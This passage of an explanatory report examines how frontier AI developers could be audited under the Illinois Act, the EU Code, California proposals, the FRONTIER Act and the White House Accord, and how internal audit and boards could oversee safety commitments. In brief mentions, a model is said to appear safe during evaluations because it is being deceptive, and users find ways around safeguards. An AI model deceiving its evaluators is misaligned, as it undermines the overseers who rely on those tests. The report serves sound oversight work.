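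A California bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. Legislators could also postpone the California duty, as they did with registration under AB 1405. For planning, companies can reasonably assume that a California mandate could arrive as early as the first Illinois audit but is more likely to come later.

### The FRONTIER Act

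Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the federal auditor would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. That is a harder question than the Illinois auditor's. OpenAI supports independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

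The frequency of these audits is still undecided. A discussion draft from June would have required them twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft, including its auditing provisions.

The bill could also affect the Illinois audit. Section 9(b) of the July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. The full text of the revision had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

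Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The Illinois audit would be difficult to judge because each law could be stricter in some respect. Illinois requires a yearly audit and a published report, which might exceed the final federal requirements, but the federal auditor would also judge adequacy. A company might have to satisfy both laws.

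The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect them to take up AI policy but find it unclear what form that will take, and suggest that states may move faster.

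### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that determines whether the controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems;
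3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls, monitoring and detection;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of the internal team and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what methods auditors should use and whether anyone will publish the results.

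The companies have since agreed to dates. After a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the White House announced that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

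A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for what the auditor will examine. It could meet all of these dates with a contract, a few appointments and a committee meeting, but an auditor who arrived in February 2027 would then have hardly any record of the controls in operation. The dates are still useful to a company preparing for Illinois, because if its controls are running by the end of January 2027, it has eleven months to find and fix their faults before the Illinois framework duty begins.

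OpenAI has linked its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to the Accord, ITPro reported. Their work under these agreements may be enough to keep the pledge, since the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but it would not replace the Illinois audit.

### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime and status | Criteria | Auditor or assessor | Frequency | Recipient of the results | Start date |
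|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act: law with a future date | Section 10, including the company's own framework | Independent auditor hired by the company | Yearly | The company; the public and state officials get a redacted copy | 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: law in force, with a voluntary code | Systemic risks of a model | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | By model | The company and the AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
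| California AB 1405 and SB 813: law, but no duty to be audited | Controls needed to comply with state law (AB 1405) | Registered auditor, who may also be an IVO | When the company chooses | The company that commissions the audit | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| California's November report: recommendation | Standards set by the state | Licensed IVO, possibly assigned by the state | Ongoing | State regulators, unredacted | None |
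| FRONTIER Act: bill | Whether safety protocols keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Independent organisation | Twice a year in the June draft; now open | Open until the revised text appears | None |
| White House Accord: voluntary pledge | The company's internal controls | External auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Independent board committee | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### What a company can build once

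Most of the structure can serve every regime. Each needs a current list of models and releases, written safety rules, controls that leave records, and a secure way for outsiders to see confidential material. The invented company's signed risk assessments, for example, would be useful beyond the Illinois audit. An evaluator under the EU Code could use them and the deployment log to confirm that she had tested the version on sale, and a federal auditor would read them to decide whether the reasoning was good enough. The same files would serve all three if staff had recorded the reasons for each decision as well as the signature.

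Only the Accord mentions the internal team and the board committee by name. A team that checks controls throughout the year would give the Illinois auditor far more to examine, and it could also do the yearly self-assessment under the EU Code. A committee that follows up on findings would be useful under any of these regimes, because every outside assessment is likely to find something to fix.

### Where the regimes conflict

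The most serious conflict is between a company's own framework and standards set by a state. Suppose that a framework promises that a model will refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests about biology, while a future California standard asks for 95 per cent. A model that refuses 97 per cent would meet the state standard but breach the framework, so the company would pass in California and have a deviation in Illinois. With a promise of 80 per cent and a result of 85, it would be the other way round. (These figures are invented.)

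A state minimum would limit how far a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, but the company would still have a reason to promise no more than that. Staff should record the actual test result and the method, not only that the model passed, because an auditor who applies a different threshold can't use a "pass" alone.

Deadlines for incident reports differ too. Illinois allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, which the November report would cut to 48 hours. A company could adopt 48 hours from the first reasonable suspicion as its internal target for both states. Keeping that target out of the framework would be safer, because including it would make it a legal duty.

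The confidentiality rules are harder to reconcile. Under the Accord, audit findings go to a board committee and may stay there. Illinois publishes a redacted report, and California's proposal would send regulators the full findings. Managers who expect regulators to read everything may discuss problems aloud and write little down, which would leave the auditor without evidence. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which findings staff must record and who may see them.

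A company rushing to meet the Accord's December deadline might ask its new external auditor to help design the controls that the auditor will then assess. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own prior work, so this help could disqualify the auditor from a covered audit in California.

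## Safety commitments that an auditor can test

Work starts with the framework's wording, because the controls and records depend on it. If a company decides only after six months that "release" includes customer previews, its records will have gaps that nobody can honestly fill. Careless wording is also easier to correct before the Illinois framework duty begins. Homewood and colleagues add that interpreting a company's commitments may take significant time during the review if the company has no internal documents that clarify them.

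### What makes a criterion suitable

American attestation standards govern how accountants report on whether something meets stated criteria. An auditor who follows them may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, objective, measurable and complete.

Criteria are relevant if they bear on what readers want to know. An auditor could easily test a promise that the safety team will meet every Monday, but readers would learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from knowing that the developer kept it.

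Objective criteria are free from bias, which is hard to achieve when a company decides for itself whether a duty has arisen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to an outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", but Anthropic's own executives, board or trustees judge whether the redactions are significant.

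Measurable criteria allow two competent auditors with the same facts to reach roughly the same answer. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what this means in practice, but two auditors could still disagree about how much remaining risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

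Audit criteria are complete if they omit nothing that would change a reader's decision. Anthropic's risk reports must cover every public model, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. An auditor could therefore confirm that each report covered the required models and still know little about the other internal models.

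The international standard, ISAE 3000, lists similar properties. It lets auditors presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something suggests otherwise, but they can't presume this about criteria a company wrote for itself, such as a framework.

### Sorting the current commitments

A company first has to decide which document it is sorting. Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) on 17 April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* dates from 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

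Anthropic and OpenAI also have separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, and its Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond the law. An Illinois auditor would probably judge a company against the document it publishes to satisfy the Act. However, the older policies also describe how the companies manage catastrophic risk, so the auditor might ask why she should ignore them. A developer can avoid this argument by stating which document is its Illinois framework and whether that framework includes any part of the other document.

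The table sorts some of these developers' commitments. The Google DeepMind entries come from the summary on the company's website. One OpenAI entry comes from safeguards that the company announced outside its framework. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the announcement, made on 18 November 2026, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The sorting is a judgement, and an auditor might sort some entries differently.

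| Developer | Commitment | Class | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Testable | Publication dates |
| Anthropic | Share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees | Testable | A list of recipients |
| OpenAI | Be able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction | Testable | Timed stops |
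| Anthropic | Analyse the risks of a public model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Testable with definitions | A measure of capability and the size of difference that counts |
| Anthropic | Keep its filters against weapons misuse "at least as robust" as its first ones | Testable with definitions | A fixed set of attacks, with the first filters' results |
| Google DeepMind | Detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle" | Testable with definitions | The stages at which staff must test |
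| OpenAI | Apply safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Testable with definitions | A limit on remaining risk and the evidence required |
| Google DeepMind | Involve external parties "where required or appropriate" | Untestable | A condition that makes their involvement compulsory |
| Anthropic | "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk | Untestable | A promise in place of an expectation |

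A commitment with a numerical deadline may still not be testable. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. An auditor can count the 30 days, but they start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a company that never made one would never miss the deadline. Requiring the company to decide whether a model poses such risks within, say, 14 days of the model's first internal use would fix this.

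Loosely worded thresholds can still lead to consequential decisions. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. OpenAI attached no number to "many", yet it decided in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the level and needed stronger safeguards. An auditor could examine how OpenAI reached that decision, but would find it much harder to show that an earlier model should have received the same label.

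Homewood and colleagues recommend "if-then" commitments for clauses that leave everything to the company's discretion. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on its models' capabilities and safeguards, and the researchers suggest naming the conditions that would trigger a consultation. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it expected its security measures to "evolve substantially", and the researchers suggest specifying which sources the company will consult, how it will choose new measures, and who will implement them.

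### One promise rewritten

Suppose the invented company from earlier sections has promised, "When a model reaches our threshold for biological risk, we will apply appropriate safeguards." An auditor cannot tell from this sentence when the duty starts or what would breach it. A testable version needs six parts. The tests and figures below are invented.

| Part | New wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the threshold if it scores 60 per cent or more on biology test B. A model with no valid score from the past 30 days counts as having reached it. |
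| Action | We give nobody outside the company access to such a model, including previews for single customers, until it refuses at least 95 per cent of the requests in test R. |
| Owner | The head of risk approves the results. The release manager cannot open access without her approval. |
| Deadline | She gives approval before the first outside access. If we find that a released model has reached the threshold, we meet the 95 per cent standard within seven days or withdraw the model. |
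| Record | The release system stores the exact model version, the raw output of both tests, the reasons for approval, and the times of approval and first access. |
| Exception | The chief executive may allow access without approval for up to 14 days, only for testing by a government body. He gives written reasons and informs the board's risk committee within 24 hours. |

The second sentence of the trigger matters most because without it the company could avoid the duty by not testing. The exception lets the company do something reasonable without breaking its commitment, and gives the auditor a procedure to check.

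With this wording the auditor can decide individual cases. If a model scored 58 per cent last week, the company has nothing further to do under this rule. If a customer received a preview of an unapproved model that had scored 70 per cent, she records a deviation. If a government laboratory received the same model for ten days, she looks for the chief executive's letter and checks when the committee heard about it.

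However, precise wording can bind a company to an outdated test that no longer measures the danger. Anthropic gave this reason for removing several figures from its policy in October 2024, including a requirement to use 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities during tests. One remedy is to keep the duty in the framework and put the tests and figures in a dated annex. The head of risk could then change a test, but only before seeing any model's results on it. If the annex counts as part of the framework, the Illinois Act would still require the company to publish any material change to it, with a justification.

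Staff could also train the model to refuse the exact requests in test R while still answering similar ones. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against such gaming. The company could guard against it by withholding the requests from the team that trains the model.

### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues wrote about voluntary reviews, but their methods also suit a mandatory audit. A reviewer could read the framework as it stands and interpret it herself. She could turn it into a list of controls, using the six-part rule above as a starting point, and check each one. Or she could describe the processes behind the framework and grade how mature each one is.

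They combine these methods with other choices into three packages. In the minimalist package, the reviewer interprets the framework as written, using documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. The more ambitious package adds a short list of controls, internal procedural documents, staff interviews and a yearly schedule. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. In the comprehensive package, the reviewer uses a full list of controls and examines technical systems, and the company publishes a summary. Illinois will require more disclosure than the comprehensive package does, but it will not require companies to delay any actions.

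One of their smaller proposals is to ask the reviewer to list every commitment that needs a clearer definition. The list would be especially useful from a review commissioned in 2027, because the company could use it to fix its framework before the Illinois duty begins.

Such reviews have hardly begun. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to commission one "on approximately an annual basis", covering its main procedural commitments but not "substantive outcomes". It does not appear to have published any results by December 2026. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and in October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, but they concern how dangerous the models are, not whether Anthropic has kept its commitments.

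The most informative published account of compliance is Anthropic's own. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the policy's first year:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
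- In one domain it had not designed the evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. An outside auditor might have agreed, but would also have asked how the company searched for shortfalls and whether there were others. Precise wording made it possible to find that an evaluation was three days late, which nobody could have done under a promise to test "regularly".

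### When the framework changes during the audit period

After missing the three-month limit, Anthropic extended it to six months, explaining that the shorter limit had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. That may well be a good reason, but an auditor would still judge the late evaluation against the limit that applied at the time.

An auditor will often need more than one version of a developer's safety framework. Google DeepMind has published a new version roughly every seven to nine months since May 2024. Anthropic replaced Version 2.2 on 24 February 2026 and had reached Version 3.4 by 8 July, so an audit of 2026 would involve at least six versions. Version 3.4 shows why exact dates matter. Before it took effect, Anthropic had to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Afterwards, it had to share them with at least 200 employees.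 Sharing a report with only 250 people would probably have broken the rule in June, but would have been compliant in August.

For each version, a company should therefore keep the full text, the date and time it took effect, a comparison with the previous text, the reasons for each change, and the name of whoever approved it. Anthropic already publishes dated versions and the reasons for changes, with marked-up comparisons for most versions. A company also needs a rule for work under way when a change takes effect, such as an evaluation that began under the old threshold and ended under the new one.

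The Illinois Act gives developers 30 days to publish a material change, so staff could be following a version the public has not seen. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which avoids this gap. An auditor should also compare the dates of changes with the dates of test results. If a company raised a threshold two days after a model had crossed it, the auditor would want evidence that the company had planned the change beforehand.

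Some commitments change without a new version of the framework. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, its policy requires it to either keep following that description or track and report noteworthy changes, so each report can add to what an auditor has to test.

### The incentive to promise less

The main objection to auditing companies against their own frameworks is that it rewards modest promises. Illinois can penalise a developer for breaching its framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a promise of 80 per cent to one of 99 per cent.

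Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 seems to support the objection. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

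The rewrite came eight weeks after California began to penalize breaches of framework commitments. But Anthropic says it made the change because a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Anthropic had also already published a separate compliance framework for California, which probably reduced the legal risk of keeping the old promise.

Two developers cut back their safety commitments before California passed its law, which weakens the case that penalties cause such retreats. Anthropic removed figures from its policy in 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. Companies evidently have other reasons to promise less, including competition and finding that a promise is hard to keep. An audit requirement may add to these reasons, but nobody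 can yet measure by how much, because no mandatory audit has taken place.

The February rewrite also added duties that are easier to audit, such as regular risk reports. A subtler danger is that companies will replace promises about how safe their models are with promises about paperwork. An auditor could then report excellent compliance even though the public had lost the commitment it cared about most.

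The separate legal documents are more direct evidence that enforcement affects where companies put their promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Anthropic says it has two documents so that its main policy can concentrate on the most important measures without expanding to meet every legal obligation. The criticism and the explanation could both be true. Companies also make very specific promises when a breach carries little legal risk. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its filters that would match or outperform outside researchers, and it specifies how the two would be compared. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026,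 but it describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

Lawmakers can prevent omissions by prescribing what a framework must contain. The Illinois Act, for example, requires a framework to cover ten topics, including internal use. But a developer could still write that it monitors internal use "where appropriate", and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that nobody can meaningfully audit commitments that vague.

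State standards would go further, because a company could not lower them by rewriting its framework. The NYU center urges other states to define what counts as an adequate framework, but acknowledges that experts still dispute the safety benchmarks such a definition would need. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also judge companies against regulations and industry best practices. That would give companies less incentive to write a modest framework, but auditors would have to decide which practices are best.

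METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already compares developers' frameworks publicly, and its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers wording that anyone may copy. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the latest version's higher security standard but called its new governance section thin. Outside readers sometimes get companies to change their frameworks. After some readers found Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research ambiguous, the company clarified it in Version 3.1 of its own framework. That correction placed little burden on the company, and there is less reason to expect readers to win back a promise that a company dropped because it was burdensome.

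According to *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), Anthropic argued that California's law would stop companies from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments. The Illinois duty to justify material changes has the same effect. A developer may still promise less, but it must do so publicly and give a reason that others can check.

Audits could strengthen some promises. Anthropic has said that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own development if necessary. Such evidence is scarce now, and published audits could supply part of it, but only if the competitors' frameworks contain commitments strict enough that meeting them would provide evidence about the risk.

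## Named owners, internal audit and the board

Under the rewritten promise about biological risk, the head of risk must approve a model's test results before anyone outside the company can use the model. An Illinois auditor will want to know who produces those results, who checks that the head of risk examined them properly, and what the directors do if she did not. Many companies organise this work according to the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the global association for internal auditors.

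The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and so take its risks. The second line sets rules for handling those risks, gives expert help and monitors whether people follow the rules. The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. Other checks by employees do not count as internal audit here.

### Who belongs in each line

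*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could assign these roles, and the posts in the table mostly follow it. The tasks are those of the invented company, which has promised not to release any model without a signed risk assessment.

| Role | Posts | Task under the release rule | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Research leads and product managers, under a chief technology officer or chief scientist | Test the model, draft the assessment, carry out the release | Chief executive |
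| Second line | Head of risk, legal and compliance staff | Set the tests, challenge the draft, sign or refuse | Chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third line | Head of internal audit | Compare signatures with the deployment log and test whether the rule works | The board's audit committee |
| Board | Directors who are not executives | Question the reports and make management fix what they reveal | Shareholders or other owners |

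Schuett advises against dividing ultimate responsibility for AI risk between several executives, because each may then feel less responsible. He also generally advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job. The second recommendation is hard to follow at a frontier developer, where safety researchers may be the only people who understand the tests. One solution is for the researchers to run the tests while the head of risk remains answerable for the decision.

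The customer preview that the invented company released without an assessment shows what each role adds. A sales manager who knew the rule would have recognised the preview as a release. If he missed it, the head of risk could have found the preview by comparing her signed assessments with the deployment log each month. If she never made that comparison, internal audit could have discovered the omission and told the board.

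The head of risk reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports on how far directors can trust that assessment. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) recommends that a board's audit committee examine whether the three lines work, with an outside auditor's help if necessary.

### When one person holds two roles

Suppose the research lead who built a model also decides whether its test results are good enough. The model scores 59 per cent on a biology test with a threshold of 60, and the launch is on Monday. She may honestly believe another run is unnecessary, but she also has a strong incentive to believe it. A separate head of risk could at least ask how much the score varies between runs.

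If the head of risk also leads internal audit, nobody independent examines the rules she wrote. Her procedure left out customer previews, so an audit based on her list of releases would miss them too. Even if she found the gap, she would have to report her own mistake to the board. The same problem arises when an engineer moves to internal audit and tests the deployment log she built. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before staff audit controls they recently helped to design.

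The head of risk's power to refuse a release creates a less obvious overlap between the first and second lines. Schuett places a legal team in the second line only if it supports other people's decisions and cannot make them itself. By that test, a head of risk who can block a release is partly in the first line, because she shares responsibility for what the company releases. Removing this power would separate the two lines more clearly, but it would also make her objections easier to ignore. It is probably better to let her keep it and have internal audit examine how she uses it.

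### What empowerment means in practice

The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel but does not define either term. The conditions below are inferences about what an auditor could reasonably look for.

| Condition | What the company could show | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Written authority | A board resolution listing the decisions the officer can take alone | Compare it with who took those decisions during the year |
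| Power to stop a release | A release system that stays closed without her approval | Attempt a release without approval in a test environment |
| Budget | Money and staff that the executives she checks cannot cut | Look for tests that she shortened or dropped for lack of either |
| Access to the board | Regular meetings with directors, without the chief executive | Read the minutes and interview the directors |
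| Protection from dismissal | A rule that only the board can remove her or reduce her pay | Read her contract and ask why the last officer left |

An officer who refused two releases last year and was not overruled has shown that she has real power. If she refused none, the auditor can't conclude that she lacked it, since every model may have met the standard. The auditor could then look at smaller disputes, such as a request for more testing that delayed a launch by a week. The auditor should also look for exceptions made over the officer's objections, because a formal veto has no effect if the chief executive always overrules it.

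State law only partly protects the head of risk from dismissal. She would probably be a "covered employee" under the Illinois Act, a term for staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company could not then retaliate against her for telling the authorities or her superiors, with reasonable cause, about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But refusing to sign an assessment isn't clearly a disclosure of this kind. The Act might allow a chief executive to dismiss her for delaying too many launches, so the company would need its own rule against this.

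An officer's power also depends on the rule she is enforcing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's old commitment to pause as a binary trigger. An officer could invoke that commitment against a colleague who wanted to continue. Under the more flexible policy of February 2026, she has to rely more on persuading colleagues that a pause is justified.

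### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) gives three reasons for creating one. Internal auditors could find safety practices that look sound on paper but do not work. They could give the board information that hasn't passed through the executives it supervises. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, who may trust them more than a manager, although Schuett concedes that this is not a typical internal audit task.

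His example of a practice that may not work is model evaluation. A company might never test for a certain ability, or its laboratory tests might not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. The people who built the model often run the tests and have reasons to play down a bad result. A model might also behave well only because it is being deceptive. Internal auditors could ask how the company chose its tests, attend the meetings that discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only its formal requirements, since the company would lose a great deal by keeping a commitment to pause.

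There is little evidence that this structure reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model helps companies meet their risk objectives. He cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent said that their organisation followed the model, but this shows only that it is popular. The model became popular only after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, although it already existed and some banks may have applied it badly. The research on internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, the result concerns perceived risk in ordinary businesses, which is very different from preventing a biological attack.

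The Illinois audit may be reason enough to build an internal audit team, even if internal audit doesn't make catastrophes less likely. The external auditor has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, and a team that has tested them throughout the year will know where they fail and can get those failures fixed before the auditor arrives. This would still be a poor reason to build a team that only prepares files.

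### What internal audit should examine

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible work into reviews of models, systems and governance. They use judgement rather than measurement to rate each by how quickly its findings become outdated, how much it costs the company and how much it slows releases.

| Review | What it examines | How fast assurance decays | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
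| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | High | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response, protection of model weights | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Decision rights, escalation, board oversight, compliance with the framework | Low | Low | Low |
| All three together | The whole chain from model to board | Low | High | Medium |

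Model reviews examine the danger directly, but their findings become outdated as users discover new ways around the safeguards. They also need scarce specialists and may force a team to repeat tests just before a launch. System reviews can draw on established IT auditing methods, and access controls change more slowly than models. However, a system review can show that the company would notice a successful attack on its safeguards but not how often such attacks succeed.

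Governance reviews mostly involve reading documents and interviewing staff. They are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss what is happening in the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit agency. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in a huge data breach in 2017.

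A developer preparing for the Illinois audit should probably start with reviews of governance and systems, because the external auditor will examine compliance and controls. It could then add a few model reviews where a commitment depends on a technical claim. For example, if the framework relies on a filter to block requests about weapons, internal audit should check at least once that the filter works as the company has described, as well as confirming that someone approved it.

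### Who should do the work

A company can employ its internal auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know how teams really work and can track fixes over time, but people outside the company may dismiss their findings because the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start faster and brings tested methods, but the company has to share more confidential information outside its own walls, and the firm may be lenient with a client that also buys its consulting services.

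Gomez and colleagues consider the combined arrangement the most flexible. An employee leads the function, controls the audit plan and can reserve the most sensitive files for herself, while outside specialists join particular reviews. The arrangement requires clear rules about who owns each finding, or each side may assume the other is following it up. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a shared one and then to a largely in-house team by 2024.

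A developer without an internal audit team could follow the same route. An outside firm could begin with governance reviews, which don't require access to model weights, while the developer recruits a permanent head of internal audit. That firm should not also conduct the Illinois audit, because it would be judging its own work.

### How often to audit

IIA standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year as the basis for the audit plan, and IIA guidance recommends reviewing it quarterly. Gomez and colleagues show why a yearly plan may be too slow for this industry. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattackers who used its model but still closely directed operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors following a plan written that summer could have been examining the wrong risks by the end of the year.

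Across industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries because each one can occupy auditors and staff for several weeks. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or for the period after a serious incident, when the board needs to know whether the repair has lasted. For unexpected problems, they suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which give limited assurance. Major releases are about 110 days apart, so even a rapid review would take up to half the time between releases.

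Some checks can run continuously. At the invented company, software could compare the deployment log with the signed approvals every night and alert internal audit to any release without a signed approval. It would have found the customer preview within a day, as long as the preview appeared in the log. Such tools are expensive to build, and somebody has to check that they still work.

### What the board has to do

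Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, already requires signatory companies to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how they identify and control systemic risk. They must report the results to their board or an equivalent body. They may choose whether employees or outsiders carry out the assessment, so internal audit is one way to meet the commitment.

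Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The board's audit committee can reduce this dependence if it approves the internal audit plan, appoints and removes the head of internal audit, and meets with that person without management present. It also needs a list of unresolved findings, each with an owner and a date. If the same gap in the release rule appears on the list for three quarters in a row, the directors should ask the responsible executive why and record the answer in the minutes, which will help an outside auditor establish whether the board exercised oversight.

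The company should also decide in advance what happens after a serious finding, so that directors don't have to invent a procedure during a crisis. The National Law Review points out that the White House Accord doesn't prescribe what its independent board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee's charter could fill this gap, for example by suspending similar releases until the directors have voted.

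A frontier developer's board could soon receive reports from model evaluators, security certifiers, internal audit and the Illinois auditor, all written in different terms. Schuett warns that directors can tire of such reports and still miss gaps between them. For example, they might believe that the safety framework is effective when staff have not implemented parts of it. A single list of the company's commitments, showing who last checked each one and when, would make such gaps visible.

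### How developers assign these roles

Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a post its policy has required since the first version, according to GovAI. The officer oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources, and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer also reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and handles reports of violations.

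This designation is clear and carries considerable power, but it combines duties that the three lines model would separate. If an employee complains that a release broke the policy, the complaint could reach the person who approved the release. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated noncompliance policy with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches, which may help staff avoid this problem.

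The chief executive and the officer jointly make the final decision on each risk report and any deployment plans that follow from it. In most cases, they need only inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The trust is a body that can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already pose. An Illinois auditor would want to know what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, and whether the board has ever reversed them.

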